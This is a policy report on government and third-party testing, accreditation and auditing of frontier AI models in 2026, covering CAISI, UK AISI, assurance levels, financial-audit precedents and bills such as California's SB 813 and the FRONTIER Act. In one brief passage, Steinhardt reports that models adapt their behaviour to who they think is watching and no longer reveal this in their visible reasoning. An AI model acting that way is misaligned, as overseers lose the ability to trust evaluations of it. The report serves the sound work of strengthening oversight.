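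Some of the private tests are very small. The one on malicious cyber requests contains only 30 requests, so a model that refused them all could still comply with up to about 10% of similar requests, at 95% confidence. A single logged run could also expose the whole set. CAISI ran the Chinese models on servers it controlled, but it tested OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through cloud services, where the secrecy of the tasks depends on what the provider logs.

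President Trump created a separate process on June 2 with Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). The order makes the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) responsible for classified benchmarks of AI models' cyber capabilities. The director of the NSA, after consulting other officials, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

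The order also calls for a voluntary framework that lets developers give the government access to covered models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other "trusted partners". The order rules out using this process as a basis for mandatory licensing. Trump had refused to sign an earlier version in May, and PBS reported that some in the industry had expected a longer review period.

The White House said in August that it had finished the framework on time, but didn't publish it. Axios reported in *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The companies whose models the government would test therefore helped shape rules that outside researchers couldn't read.

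UK AISI has tested frontier models since November 2023 and gave its first public overview of the results two years later, in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The institute builds at least some of its own tests, such as the simulated AI lab in the case study by Souly, Kirk and colleagues. Developers take part voluntarily, and some also help with the research. UK AISI's partnership with Google DeepMind includes shared data and joint publications. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* describes work with UK AISI and its US counterpart to improve evaluation methods.

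| Testing programme | Who builds the tests | Validation from outside government |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI | CAISI staff, plus public tests by universities, OpenAI and others | Anyone can examine the public tests. CAISI's GLM-5.2 report names no outside reviewer for the private ones |
| Classified cyber benchmarks | Treasury, NSA and CISA | The executive order requires none |
| UK AISI | Its own staff for at least some tests | Outsiders can examine what it publishes. Its joint tests with CAISI add a second government |

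### Political pressure

In April 2026, CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, lost the job after four days. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* cites a Washington Post report that White House officials were concerned about Burns's ties to Anthropic, a former employer that was in a dispute with the administration. Burns had given up Anthropic equity to take the post. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July, although a Commerce Department official told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that the appointment was always meant to be temporary. Since then, NIST's director has run both NIST and CAISI.

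The agency is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In November, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, reported that the agency's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The story relied on two anonymous former officials. Critics feared that the White House could alter or mute findings, while others thought that being closer to the president could bring the agency more prominence and money.

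This shows that the White House can quickly replace the person in charge, though not that anyone has changed a test result. A company in a dispute with the government may reasonably doubt that the tests will be fair, and declining to take part may not be easy. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reports that in June the government used export controls to take two Anthropic models off the market until the company had strengthened their security. The stakes would be higher if the testing agency also licensed models.

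A fixed term for the director would help, but CAISI has no permanent basis in law. Even without that basis, clear rules could limit interference. If the agency publishes hashes of the tasks and thresholds in advance and has to release every score by a set date, officials can't make a test easier or withhold a result without leaving evidence. NIST's face recognition tests already work partly like this, since developers know before they submit that NIST will publish the results.

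### Secrecy

In June, a letter from the Office of Senator Budd (2026) responded to reports that CAISI had been ordered to stop publishing its findings. Budd, a Republican, argued that publication helps other researchers and that it had warned businesses about security flaws in DeepSeek's models. CAISI continued to publish some work after the letter, although the Associated Press wrote in November that it had stopped publishing its research. NIST lists CAISI's July assessment of GLM-5.2, an item on GLM-5.3 (which Z.ai released in August) and later draft guidance. But the individual models in CAISI's 2026 news items seem to be Chinese, and the GLM-5.2 report includes American models mainly for comparison. The public therefore sees little of CAISI's work under its agreements with American companies.

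The August framework is more secret. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. The non-profit Protect Democracy sued for the documents and received 132 pages in September, but Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found almost everything useful blacked out. At the end of October the government declined to hand over key documents despite an earlier agreement with the group, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

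The government has a good reason to keep the tasks secret, since a reference population depends on that secrecy. Detailed results could also show attackers which model to use. These reasons don't justify hiding the whole procedure. NIST keeps its face photos secret but publishes the test plan and the results. For a 2024 evaluation, it also invited public comments on a draft plan. An AI agency could publish what its tests cover, how it scores them and who reviewed them. If the threshold has to stay secret, reviewers with security clearances could check that the agency applied it consistently.

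The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, as outside reviewers. It objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard for covered models and decides which models meet it, with no outside validation. The centres have secure facilities and technical staff, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't rely on AI developers for income. But they depend on government funding, and some already work with the agencies they would be checking, so they would be better placed to catch technical errors than to resist political pressure.

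### Thin expertise and shared blind spots

CAISI has about an eighth of UK AISI's budget and has lost staff. Companies can supply expertise, as Microsoft does, but a company that helps design the tests also learns how they work. It would be safer for companies to advise only on general methods and the blueprint, while people outside the companies write the tasks.

A single test for everyone could also spread one mistake across the whole industry. Suppose three developers' models share a particular danger, and each test has a 20% chance of missing it. If each developer uses an independent test, the chance that all three tests miss the danger is 0.2³, or 0.8%. If all three use the same reference test, the chance is 20%. Separate tests often share assumptions, so the real advantage of using several would be smaller.

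Hiring several teams of task writers recovers some of that advantage, and cooperation between countries can recover more. UK AISI and CAISI jointly assessed the cyber capabilities of Kimi K3, another Chinese model, in July 2026. However, they used ExploitBench, a public test that CAISI also used for GLM-5.2. CAISI also runs its agent tests with Inspect, UK AISI's software. A flaw in ExploitBench or Inspect could therefore give both institutes wrong results.

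They would learn more if each wrote its own secret tasks from a common blueprint and both ran the two sets on the same model. Large differences between the two sets' results would suggest a blind spot in one of them. More countries could eventually join. MLex's *Global AI safety institutes share consensus and questions on AI evaluations* (2026) reports that the international network of institutes has agreed on principles for reproducibility and transparency, and Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026) names France, Germany and Canada as possible partners for Britain.

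The reference test could also serve as a minimum, with developers and independent groups still running their own tests. When one of them finds a danger that the reference test missed, the agency can write new tasks to cover it and retest every company's models.

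## What does accreditation do, and who checks the auditors?

Government institutes are too small to examine every frontier developer in depth, so many proposals from 2026 give part of the work to private auditors. But if developers can hire any firm they like, they can choose a weak one. On September 29 the White House released an accord with several large AI companies that calls for outside auditors or evaluators. Desai (2026) objects in *Schellman CEO* that the accord doesn't define who qualifies, what independence requires or how assessors should handle conflicts of interest. Accreditation is one way to fill that gap, because a higher body vouches for the auditor and can stop doing so if the auditor's work gets worse.

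### Four kinds of recognition

| Kind | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | The auditor's name is on a list. Whoever keeps the list may check little beyond the application | California's new registry of AI evaluators |
| Certification | A product, process or person meets a stated standard | AIUC-1, a certificate for AI agents |
| Licensing | The state permits someone to practise, and practising without permission is illegal | Certified public accountants |
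| Accreditation | A higher body vouches that an auditor is competent and impartial for particular kinds of work | A laboratory with recognition for measuring lead in drinking water |

Accreditation, licensing and certification are easy to mix up. BSA (2024), a software industry group, writes that an accountants' institute "accredits" accountants "licensed" to do security audits through a "certification process". Johnson (2026) reports that California passed its registry law in September, alongside a separate law on standards for verification organisations. Being on the registry doesn't by itself mean that an evaluator is any good.

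Accreditation bodies already recognise firms that certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how an organisation manages AI. The certificate covers things like policies, responsibilities and records. A developer could earn one from an accredited firm without anyone examining the 1,000 tasks its team dropped from the water test.

### How a laboratory earns accreditation

Three international standards define the accreditation chain for laboratories and inspectors. ISO/IEC 17011 covers the accreditation bodies at the top, such as UKAS in Britain. ISO/IEC 17025 covers laboratories, which measure things, and ISO/IEC 17020 covers inspection bodies, which judge whether something meets a requirement. In the water example, running the break-in tasks would be laboratory work, while deciding whether the safeguards satisfy the developer's policy would be closer to inspection. iTeh Standards'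 *Artificial Intelligence Conformity Assessment* describes a document on how this family of standards could apply to AI.

A laboratory applies for accreditation to carry out particular tests, which make up its scope. Assessors check its competence by reviewing staff training, equipment and evidence that its methods work, and by watching staff carry out tests. Accreditation for measuring lead in water doesn't cover testing food, and an AI auditor might likewise be accredited for cyber tests but not biological ones.

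The laboratory must also identify and reduce threats to its impartiality, such as its ownership. The 2012 edition of ISO/IEC 17020 defines three degrees of independence for inspection bodies. A Type A body can't design, make, sell or use the kind of thing it inspects. A Type B body is an in-house unit that inspects only for its own organisation. A Type C body may make the kind of thing it inspects and also inspect for others, if it has internal safeguards. A developer's own testing team could at best be Type B. Even a Type A body may take fees from the company it inspects, so accreditation doesn't settle who should pay for inspections.

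Laboratories then have to prove themselves in proficiency tests. An organiser sends the same sample to many laboratories and scores each result as:

z = (x − X) / σ

Here x is the laboratory's result, X is the reference value and σ is the spread the organiser considers acceptable. A score between −2 and 2 is satisfactory, and a score of 3 or more in either direction is a failure. Anything in between is a warning.

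Suppose an accreditor sends several AI auditors the same frozen model with the water safeguards. Its failure rate was 6% in a very large reference test, and the accreditor sets σ at 1.5 percentage points. An auditor that reports 7% scores 0.67 and passes. One that reports 2.5% scores −2.33 and gets a warning, and one that reports 1% scores −3.33 and fails. To test auditors who search for hidden behaviour, the accreditor could send a mix of harmless models and models with planted flaws.

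Under ISO/IEC 17011, accreditation bodies visit each laboratory at least every two years and reassess its whole scope of accreditation at least every five. They can narrow that scope, or suspend or withdraw the accreditation. They can't sell testing or consultancy, and their peers from other countries evaluate them under international recognition agreements.

Two parts of this chain would transfer badly to frontier AI. A chemist can prepare a water sample with a known amount of lead, but the true rate of a rare, dangerous behaviour in a model is hard to establish. Visits every two years are also too infrequent when methods for testing models go out of date within months. Accreditors can partly solve the second problem by granting a flexible scope, which lets a laboratory update its methods within a field without applying again.

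### Four levels of assurance

Accreditation describes the auditor, but readers also need to know how deep a particular audit went. Brundage and colleagues propose AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to convey this. A high level means the auditor has good grounds for its conclusion, even if that conclusion is that the company's safeguards are very poor.

| Level | Length | What auditors examine | What they take on trust | Feasible, as estimated in January 2026 |
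|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | One system, in several versions, with some filters switched off; a few internal documents; interviews with key staff | Most of what the company says about itself | Now |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Key systems with gray-box access; samples of training and testing logs; safety documents; past incidents; staff in several departments | That the samples are representative and the company isn't actively deceiving them | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
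| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models with white-box access; any process or decision; major decisions as they happen | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of this, plus tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Very little, though wholly new ways of cheating could still succeed | Possibly late 2027 |

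The paper describes AAL-3 as at least very difficult and AAL-4 as infeasible at the time of writing. Its dates for both depend on large investments starting soon. It recommends AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

In the water example, an AAL-1 auditor could spend three weeks on its own break-in tasks and report no evidence that the model reliably helps attackers. It would probably never learn about the developer's discarded tasks. An AAL-2 auditor would repeat a sample of the developer's tests and read some of the logs, so it would have a decent chance of noticing the discarded tasks. An AAL-3 auditor could follow the decision as the team made it. AAL-4 is for a developer that might run the embarrassing test on hidden computers and deny that it happened. Brundage and colleagues borrow this level from arms control and suggest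 it could one day help the United States and China verify an agreement on AI safety.

The levels also widen from one system to the whole company, because an audit can be right about one system and still mislead people about the company. The developer's public chat service might refuse every request about water systems while staff use an internal model with fewer filters and more permissions. The company might loosen a filter a week after the audit. Two components that are safe separately might be dangerous together, for instance when an agent splits an attack into harmless-looking steps. Or the public service might be secure while the model's weights are easy to steal, and a thief could then run the model without safeguards. For the same reason, the paper recommends that audit findings lapse when the assumptions behind them stop being true.

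The lists of what each level can detect are still informed expectations. Nobody has measured how often an AAL-2 audit catches a cherry-picked result, or whether two auditors would assign the same engagement to the same level. Proficiency tests could provide some of that evidence. Until they do, readers can learn more from an "AAL-2" label about how much access and time the auditors had than about how likely they are to be right.

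### An auditor of auditors

Brundage and colleagues want stricter rules for auditors at higher assurance levels. AAL-1 requires only ordinary disclosure of conflicts of interest. At AAL-2, auditors would need accreditation, waiting periods for staff who move between auditing and industry, and income from several sources. At AAL-3, an oversight body would receive the unredacted reports and could inspect the audit itself.

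They propose two institutions to support this. The evaluation field would set up the first, an accreditation programme with tiered certifications and endorsements for specialities. For example, a small group might hold an entry-level certification with an endorsement in cyber security, which would let it contribute to a large audit but not lead one. Policymakers would create the second, a non-profit "auditor of auditors". The government would have the final say on its standards, and it could revoke an auditor's accreditation. The non-profit form is supposed to let it change its methods as quickly as the private sector does.

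The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* proposes a federal body that would accredit auditors against minimum benchmarks and assign them to audits. It argues that two Supreme Court decisions, *Loper Bright* and *Slaughter*, have made it harder for federal agencies to act as neutral technical overseers, so Congress should have agencies oversee private auditors instead. That would keep officials away from individual test results. But officials who can withdraw accreditation can still pressure an auditor, so the clearinghouse would need some protection from politics too.

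Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, describes talks between leaders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI about an industry body to test advanced models before deployment. It would follow the example of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which regulates American stockbrokers under government supervision. If the developers chose its board, they would gain influence over the body that judges their models, so the body itself would have an independence gap.

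### The record of financial auditing

The "auditor of auditors" is modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created in 2002 after the collapse of Enron. Enron, an energy trading company, had hidden debts in partnerships it kept off its books. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, was one of the world's five largest accounting firms and employed thousands of licensed accountants. At the time, big accounting firms checked one another through peer review, and in January 2002, a month after Enron filed for bankruptcy, Deloitte gave Andersen's quality controls a clean report. That June, a jury convicted Andersen of obstructing justice by destroying documents. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then the firm had lost its clients.

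Firms that audit companies listed in the United States now have to register with the PCAOB. This registration works like a licence, because a firm that loses it can't audit those companies. The PCAOB sets auditing standards, inspects samples of completed audits and punishes violations. It inspects the largest firms every year and most others at least every three years. When inspectors criticise a firm's quality controls, the criticism stays private if the firm fixes the problem within a year, which gives firms a strong reason to fix it.

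These inspections still find a lot of poor work. In 2024 inspectors found at least one serious deficiency in 39% of the audits they reviewed, down from 46% in 2023. For the four largest firms the rate fell from 26% to 20%. A serious deficiency means the auditor lacked enough evidence for its opinion, but the client's accounts may still have been correct. Inspectors also pick many audits because they look risky, so these rates overstate how common serious deficiencies are across all audits. A PCAOB staff report released in October 2026 showed further improvement in 2025 (Bramwell, 2026, *Audit Deficiency Rates Getting Better, PCAOB Says*). The individual inspection reports on the six largest firms also showed better results (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements*).

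An overseer's tests can also leak. In 2019 KPMG paid $50 million to settle charges that included using stolen lists of audits PCAOB inspectors planned to examine. Some of those involved had moved to KPMG from the PCAOB. An AI accreditor would have to guard its proficiency tests the way a public body guards its reference tasks.

The PCAOB's position is less secure than its powers suggest. It is a private non-profit overseen by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which appoints its members. In 2010 the Supreme Court upheld the board's existence but struck down the rule that protected members from removal without good cause. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished the PCAOB and moved its work to the SEC. The Senate dropped the provision after its parliamentarian ruled that it didn't belong in a budget bill. In July 2025 the SEC's chairman asked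 the PCAOB's chair to resign. The new chair, Demetrios Logothetis, plans to overhaul the inspections (Cohn, *PCAOB chair plans to overhaul inspections*, 2026), so future deficiency rates may not be comparable with past ones.

Germany had a public overseer too, and it didn't prevent the Wirecard fraud. Wirecard, a payments company, collapsed in June 2020 after admitting that €1.9 billion of its cash probably didn't exist. EY had approved its accounts for about a decade. The Financial Times reported that for several years EY had relied on documents from a trustee and from Wirecard itself instead of asking the bank directly whether the money was there. When KPMG carried out a special investigation, it couldn't verify much of the reported income. The overseer fined EY €500,000 in 2023 and barred it for two years from taking on new audits of companies such as banks and listed firms. The overseer's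 head had already lost the job after admitting to trading Wirecard shares while the agency was looking into EY's audits.

Andersen and EY were both qualified, so an accreditor that checked only credentials would have approved them. Accreditors therefore also have to inspect finished audits and repeat some of the work. An AI auditor that accepts a developer's account of its own test logs is in much the same position as EY was when it accepted the trustee's documents.

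*Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) compared foreign auditors of companies listed in the United States, some in countries that let the PCAOB inspect them and others in countries that refused. Auditors open to inspection warned more often that a client might go out of business and reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls. This suggests that auditors are tougher on clients when someone may check their work. The two groups of countries may differ in other ways, but the comparison is better evidence than the two scandals of whether oversight usually helps.

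### Is there anything to accredit against?

Evaluators have begun to write rules for themselves. In September the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) called for evaluators that frontier companies don't own or govern, that do no other significant business with them, and that accept no payment tied to their findings. More than 200 people signed, by Johnson's count. The Forum also has a longer independence standard, AEF-1. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that AEF-1's employment check misses recent jobs at AI companies, past consulting and pending job offers, and that the standard doesn't expressly stop a developer's competitor from controlling an evaluator. These gaps support the case for accreditation, since an outside accreditor could tighten the rules and remove evaluators who break them. The gaps don't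 show that any evaluator has slanted its findings.

Accreditation could also make developers more willing to share sensitive information with assessors. The European think tank interface wants the EU's AI Office to run a clear accreditation scheme to give companies the confidence to do so.

The main objection is that no standard exists for a rigorous AI audit, as Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* reported in Scientific American in September 2026. Financial auditors, by contrast, can compare a company's books with accounting rules that existed long before the PCAOB. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited around 30 AI companies, told the magazine that an audit team needs an expert to match every role on the development team. Jacob Steinhardt of the non-profit Transluce described a problem with the tests, which is that models adapt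 their behaviour to the person they think they are talking to, and newer ones no longer show this in their visible reasoning. "We don't really know how to solve it as a field," Steinhardt said.

One objection to waiting for a standard is that it may never arrive. The forum post *The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime* accepts that no authoritative standard exists, but argues that lawmakers should require assessments first and let regulators define adequacy afterwards. Laboratory accreditation offers a middle way, because ISO/IEC 17025 lets laboratories use their own methods if they can show that the methods work. An AI accreditor could therefore start with conflicts of interest, record-keeping, statistics and proficiency tests. It shouldn't yet prescribe which tests prove a model safe, because it would probably pick the wrong ones.

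Early rules could also entrench the first firms to qualify. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a digital rights non-profit, warns of capture and "regulatory moats", according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). Having too few auditors would also weaken the accreditor's main threat, which is to withdraw accreditation. If only two or three firms can audit a frontier developer, disqualifying one could leave companies with nobody to hire. Auditors are already scarce. Fathom's *Congressional Briefing* reports that Brundage used the PCAOB's staff to show how under-resourced AI assurance is, and the PCAOB probably employs more people than the whole field of frontier testing. Narrow scopes and cheap entry tiers would help small groups qualify. A study of accreditation for Ofcom, the British communications regulator,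 describes schemes that combine verified self-assessment with formal accreditation, which could suit the lowest tier.

A third worry, shared by Brundage and colleagues, is that audits will become box-ticking. NTIA, an American telecoms agency, reported in 2024 that one commenter wanted AI audits to stick as closely as possible to yes-or-no questions if auditors could be liable for false assurance. That would protect auditors, but the answer to "did the developer test for cyber risk?" is "yes" whether the model scored 37% or 14%.

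CDT's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed system could overlook the most consequential ways harm happens, or protect AI companies more than people. Its example is a 2021 New York City law requiring audits of AI hiring tools, which it considers too narrow to have changed employers' behaviour much. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found audit reports from only 18. Because employers could largely decide for themselves whether the law covered their tools, the researchers couldn't tell how many had broken it, and better auditors wouldn't have fixed that problem.

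Many of the people who argue for accreditation would profit from it. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance. BABL AI's *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance*, which argues for borrowing the accounting model, comes from a firm that sells AI audits. *Frontier AI Auditing* has co-authors who work for UL Solutions, a large testing and certification company, and for the AI Underwriting Company, which is behind the AIUC-1 certificate. Brundage leads AVERI, a non-profit auditing institute that endorsed Illinois' audit bill, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). They may still be right, and Desai warns against making assurance too expensive for small developers. But their interest is a good reason to be sceptical when they propose entry requirements that their own firms already meet.

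Even a perfect accreditor would have power only over auditors. Miranda Bogen, who directs CDT's AI Governance Lab, says outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". Making a developer act on a bad result would probably take a contract or a law.

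## What do the laws and bills of 2026 require?

In 2026 three American states passed laws on outside audits of AI, members of Congress drafted several bills, and six AI companies signed an accord with the White House. Most of these texts would have an outsider check whether a company keeps its own promises, but very few would have anyone check the company's tests.

In the water example, dropping the 1,000 single-flaw tasks lowered the model's score from 37% to 14%, below the 20% threshold for extra safeguards. An auditor checking compliance would find that the company ran the test, compared the score with the threshold and did what its safety policy promised. The auditor would have to look for the dropped tasks only if it also had a duty to ask whether the remaining tasks support the safety claim.

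The table compares California's law, the House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) and the White House accord. It uses the final text of California's law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the July version of the FRONTIER Act, and the description of the accord in Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). The FRONTIER Act has two columns because it would create two separate reviews. An independent verification organization (IVO) would conduct one of them. American lawmakers use this term for an outside body that a government designates or licenses to assess AI.

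| | California's SB 813 | FRONTIER Act: annual audit | FRONTIER Act: IVO assessment | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Law | Bill | Bill | Voluntary promise |
| Who approves the outsider | California's Government Operations Agency | Nobody, but the firm must be competent | An Under Secretary of Commerce, by licence | Nobody |
| Is it compulsory? | No | Yes, for large developers | Yes, for very large developers | No |
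| Independence rules | Freedom from the company's control; no fee that depends on the result | No financial interest in each other; no fee that depends on the result | Independence from the AI industry, with details left to regulations | "Independent", without a definition |
| What the outsider examines | Controls needed to comply with state law | Compliance with the developer's own framework | Whether the framework, monitoring and safeguards are adequate | Whether the company's controls work |
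| Who writes the tests | The IVO proposes its own methods | The developer | The IVO proposes its own methods and the Under Secretary approves them | The company, as part of its controls |
| Who sees the results | No duty to publish audit reports | The public sees a summary and a redacted report | The government sees the full report; the public sees a summary and a redacted one | A committee of the company's board |
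| Penalties | The IVO can lose its designation | Up to $1 million per violation per day | The same, and the IVO can lose its licence | None |
| First deadline | January 1, 2028, for the state's criteria | One year after enactment | One year after the first available IVO gets a licence | December 31, 2026, to hire an auditor |

### California

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on September 9, 2026. SB 813 gives the Government Operations Agency until the start of 2028 to publish criteria for designating IVOs. Applicants must submit their qualifications and the benchmarks, metrics and methods they plan to use. The agency must also set up procedures for suspending or removing an IVO over problems such as conflicts of interest, poor records or cybersecurity lapses.

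SB 813 expressly doesn't require any developer to hire an IVO or undergo an audit, although StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) refers to "California's new audit requirements". The audits it defines cover only the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law. For frontier developers, the relevant law is mainly California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which requires large developers to write, publish and implement their own safety framework. An audit under SB 813 could therefore end up assessing a developer against its own policy.

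An IVO may do more than such an audit, since the law defines it by its expertise in assessing AI risks and choosing ways to measure them. It could write its own water tests. The agency would read about the IVO's methods in its application, and later in summaries in its annual reports, but nobody would have to rescore its results or look for faulty tasks.

Developers will also help shape the standards, because the agency must convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Including competitors makes it harder for one company to tailor the rules to its own products, but it offers less protection against rules that suit all of them.

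Earlier versions of the bill were more ambitious. According to the drafts collected in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the attorney general would originally have designated private bodies, for renewable three-year terms, to certify AI models and withdraw certificates from models that fell short. If a certified model injured someone, the court would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person showed otherwise. A later version replaced the attorney general with a new state commission. At one stage, according to a California Assembly analysis, audits would have included assessments against an "advanced safety standard" as well as checks of legal compliance.

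None of this survived, and a court can now treat an audit as relevant evidence but not as conclusive. Dropping the presumption was probably good for audit quality, because a developer seeking legal protection has an incentive to choose the most lenient certifier. But it also removed the main reason to get certified. Unless customers, insurers or another law require audits, many developers may never hire an IVO.

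AB 1405 creates a registry of AI auditors, due by 2029. Newsom's office says it sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. According to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits of frontier AI*, it also bars anyone who isn't registered from offering or conducting an AI audit.

### Illinois, Virginia and New York

Illinois is the only one of the three states that requires audits. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, in July. Large frontier developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, update it every year and hire an independent third party for an annual audit. The law also regulates the auditor's access and how the results are kept and published.

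This is an advance on voluntary testing, since a developer can no longer avoid an audit by declining to arrange one. But the audit checks compliance with the developer's own framework, so it has the weakness described in the water example. If the framework doesn't cover how the developer selects its tasks, discarding 1,000 of them might not violate it. A developer could also make audits easier to pass by writing a vaguer framework.

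Virginia has so far ordered only a study. HB 797 requires the state's Joint Commission on Technology and Science to recommend legislation for licensing independent AI auditors under a new or existing agency, with a report due on November 1. The Transparency Coalition expects legislators to consider a licensing bill in early 2027 if the process works as intended. The coalition's staff contributed to the wording in Illinois and testified for the California bills, so it isn't a neutral observer.

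New York's RAISE Act already regulates frontier developers, but according to the forum post discussed earlier, it lacks a meaningful system of third-party assessment.

### From the June draft to the FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, drafted a wide-ranging federal bill in June, the House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). Under this draft, a licensed IVO would have conducted a single "audit and assessment" of whether a frontier developer complied with the law and whether its framework was good enough.

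The draft also had a provision that would have come close to independent validation, because a public body would have checked tests built by others. It would have given CAISI a permanent basis in law and required it, among other duties, to catalogue the evaluation methods used in industry and academia and test how well they work. But CAISI could also have developed its own methods, and the draft's list of its duties doesn't include any check on those.

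The FRONTIER Act, dated July 22 and carrying only Obernolte's name, splits the single review in two. A large developer would need an annual audit of whether it follows its own framework. A very large developer would also need an IVO to assess whether that framework and its safeguards are adequate. The bill measures size over the previous three years:

| | Revenue | Spending on AI development |
|---|---|---|
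| Large developer | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion |
| Very large developer | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion |

A company with $4 billion in revenue and $12 billion in AI spending would need only the compliance audit, although it could easily have trained one of the world's most capable models. The bill's clauses on audits and licensing also include no duty to test evaluation methods like the one in the June draft.

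The July text is stricter in other respects. The June draft counted help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as a source of catastrophic risk, but it counted cyberattacks only when a model carried them out without meaningful human oversight. The July bill adds help with cyber weapons. It would therefore cover a model that helped a criminal launch a cyberattack on a town's water supply, if the attack could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The June draft probably would not have covered that model.

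Both texts cover only models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The Under Secretary could raise that threshold but not lower it. This is odd, because better algorithms let developers build equally capable models with less computing power, so dangerous models may increasingly fall below the threshold. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk from 10²⁵ operations, a tenth as many.

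#### What the IVO would check

The IVO assessment is the part of the FRONTIER Act most likely to lead to testing by someone other than the developer. To get a licence, an organisation would have to submit its proposed benchmarks and methods, explain how it will keep them up to date and show that it is independent of the AI industry. The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, a new post, would have to find every part of the plan adequate before the methods could be used, and could set up expert panels to advise on licences.

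That review would be hard to do well. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) points out that building evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want them to remains very difficult, and that experts don't agree on the main risks or how they might arise. An official reading a plan would also miss faults that appear only when a test runs.

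The Under Secretary could also order an extra assessment to "reproduce or validate assessment findings". This is the clearest provision for validation in any of the American texts. However, the assessment is optional, and the bill doesn't require a different IVO to do it, so an IVO could validate its own findings.

Under the bill, an IVO assesses whether the developer's framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards are adequate, but it does not have to write its own tests of the model. One IVO might test the model with 500 new requests for help attacking a water system, while another might read the developer's report on its own 500 requests. Both approaches could be lawful if the Under Secretary had approved them.

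The IVO would judge mitigation adequate if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account how likely and how large both are. No test of simulated break-ins can settle that, because two IVOs could agree that a model solves 37% of the tasks and still disagree about whether its medical or economic benefits justify releasing it. The bill would leave this essentially political judgement to private firms, at least at first.

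#### What happens after a bad report

An IVO would send its report to the government and the developer at the same time, at least every six months, so the developer couldn't ask for softer wording before officials saw the findings. The annual compliance audit lacks this safeguard because its report goes to the developer, which then has 30 days to publish a redacted copy.

After an IVO report, the developer would have 14 days to describe what it has done or plans to do about the recommendations. The IVO would then have seven days to say whether that is enough, and the developer would send this opinion to the Under Secretary. If the IVO later found that a clean finding no longer held, it would have to report that within seven days.

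The bill's penalties mostly enforce its procedure. A developer could be fined up to $1 million a day for failing to hire an IVO, refusing it access or withholding a response. A month of obstruction would cost at most about $30 million, a small sum for a company that has spent at least $10 billion on AI in three years. The bill sets no fine for rejecting a recommendation, although the Under Secretary's regulations could make some corrections mandatory. A developer can be fined for breaking its own framework, but not simply because an IVO considers that framework too weak.

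An IVO that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use.

The Under Secretary would have to revoke an IVO's licence if a model it had verified turned out to lack acceptable safeguards, unless the IVO had reported the problem and recommended an adequate fix. This gives IVOs good reason to report problems, though they may also fill their reports with minor warnings to protect themselves. People harmed in a catastrophe could hold an IVO liable only if they showed, by clear and convincing evidence, that its wilful misconduct caused death or serious physical injury. An IVO whose careless assessment contributed to $2 billion of damage to a water system would owe nothing if nobody was hurt.

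The system would take time to start. If the bill had become law on January 1, 2027, the licensing rules would be due by the end of June. Even if the first IVO got its licence that day, existing very large developers would have until mid-2028 to hire one. The bill doesn't require an IVO to finish an assessment before a model's release. A company that releases four models in two months could, at that rate, release twelve between six-monthly reports.

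#### The later proposals

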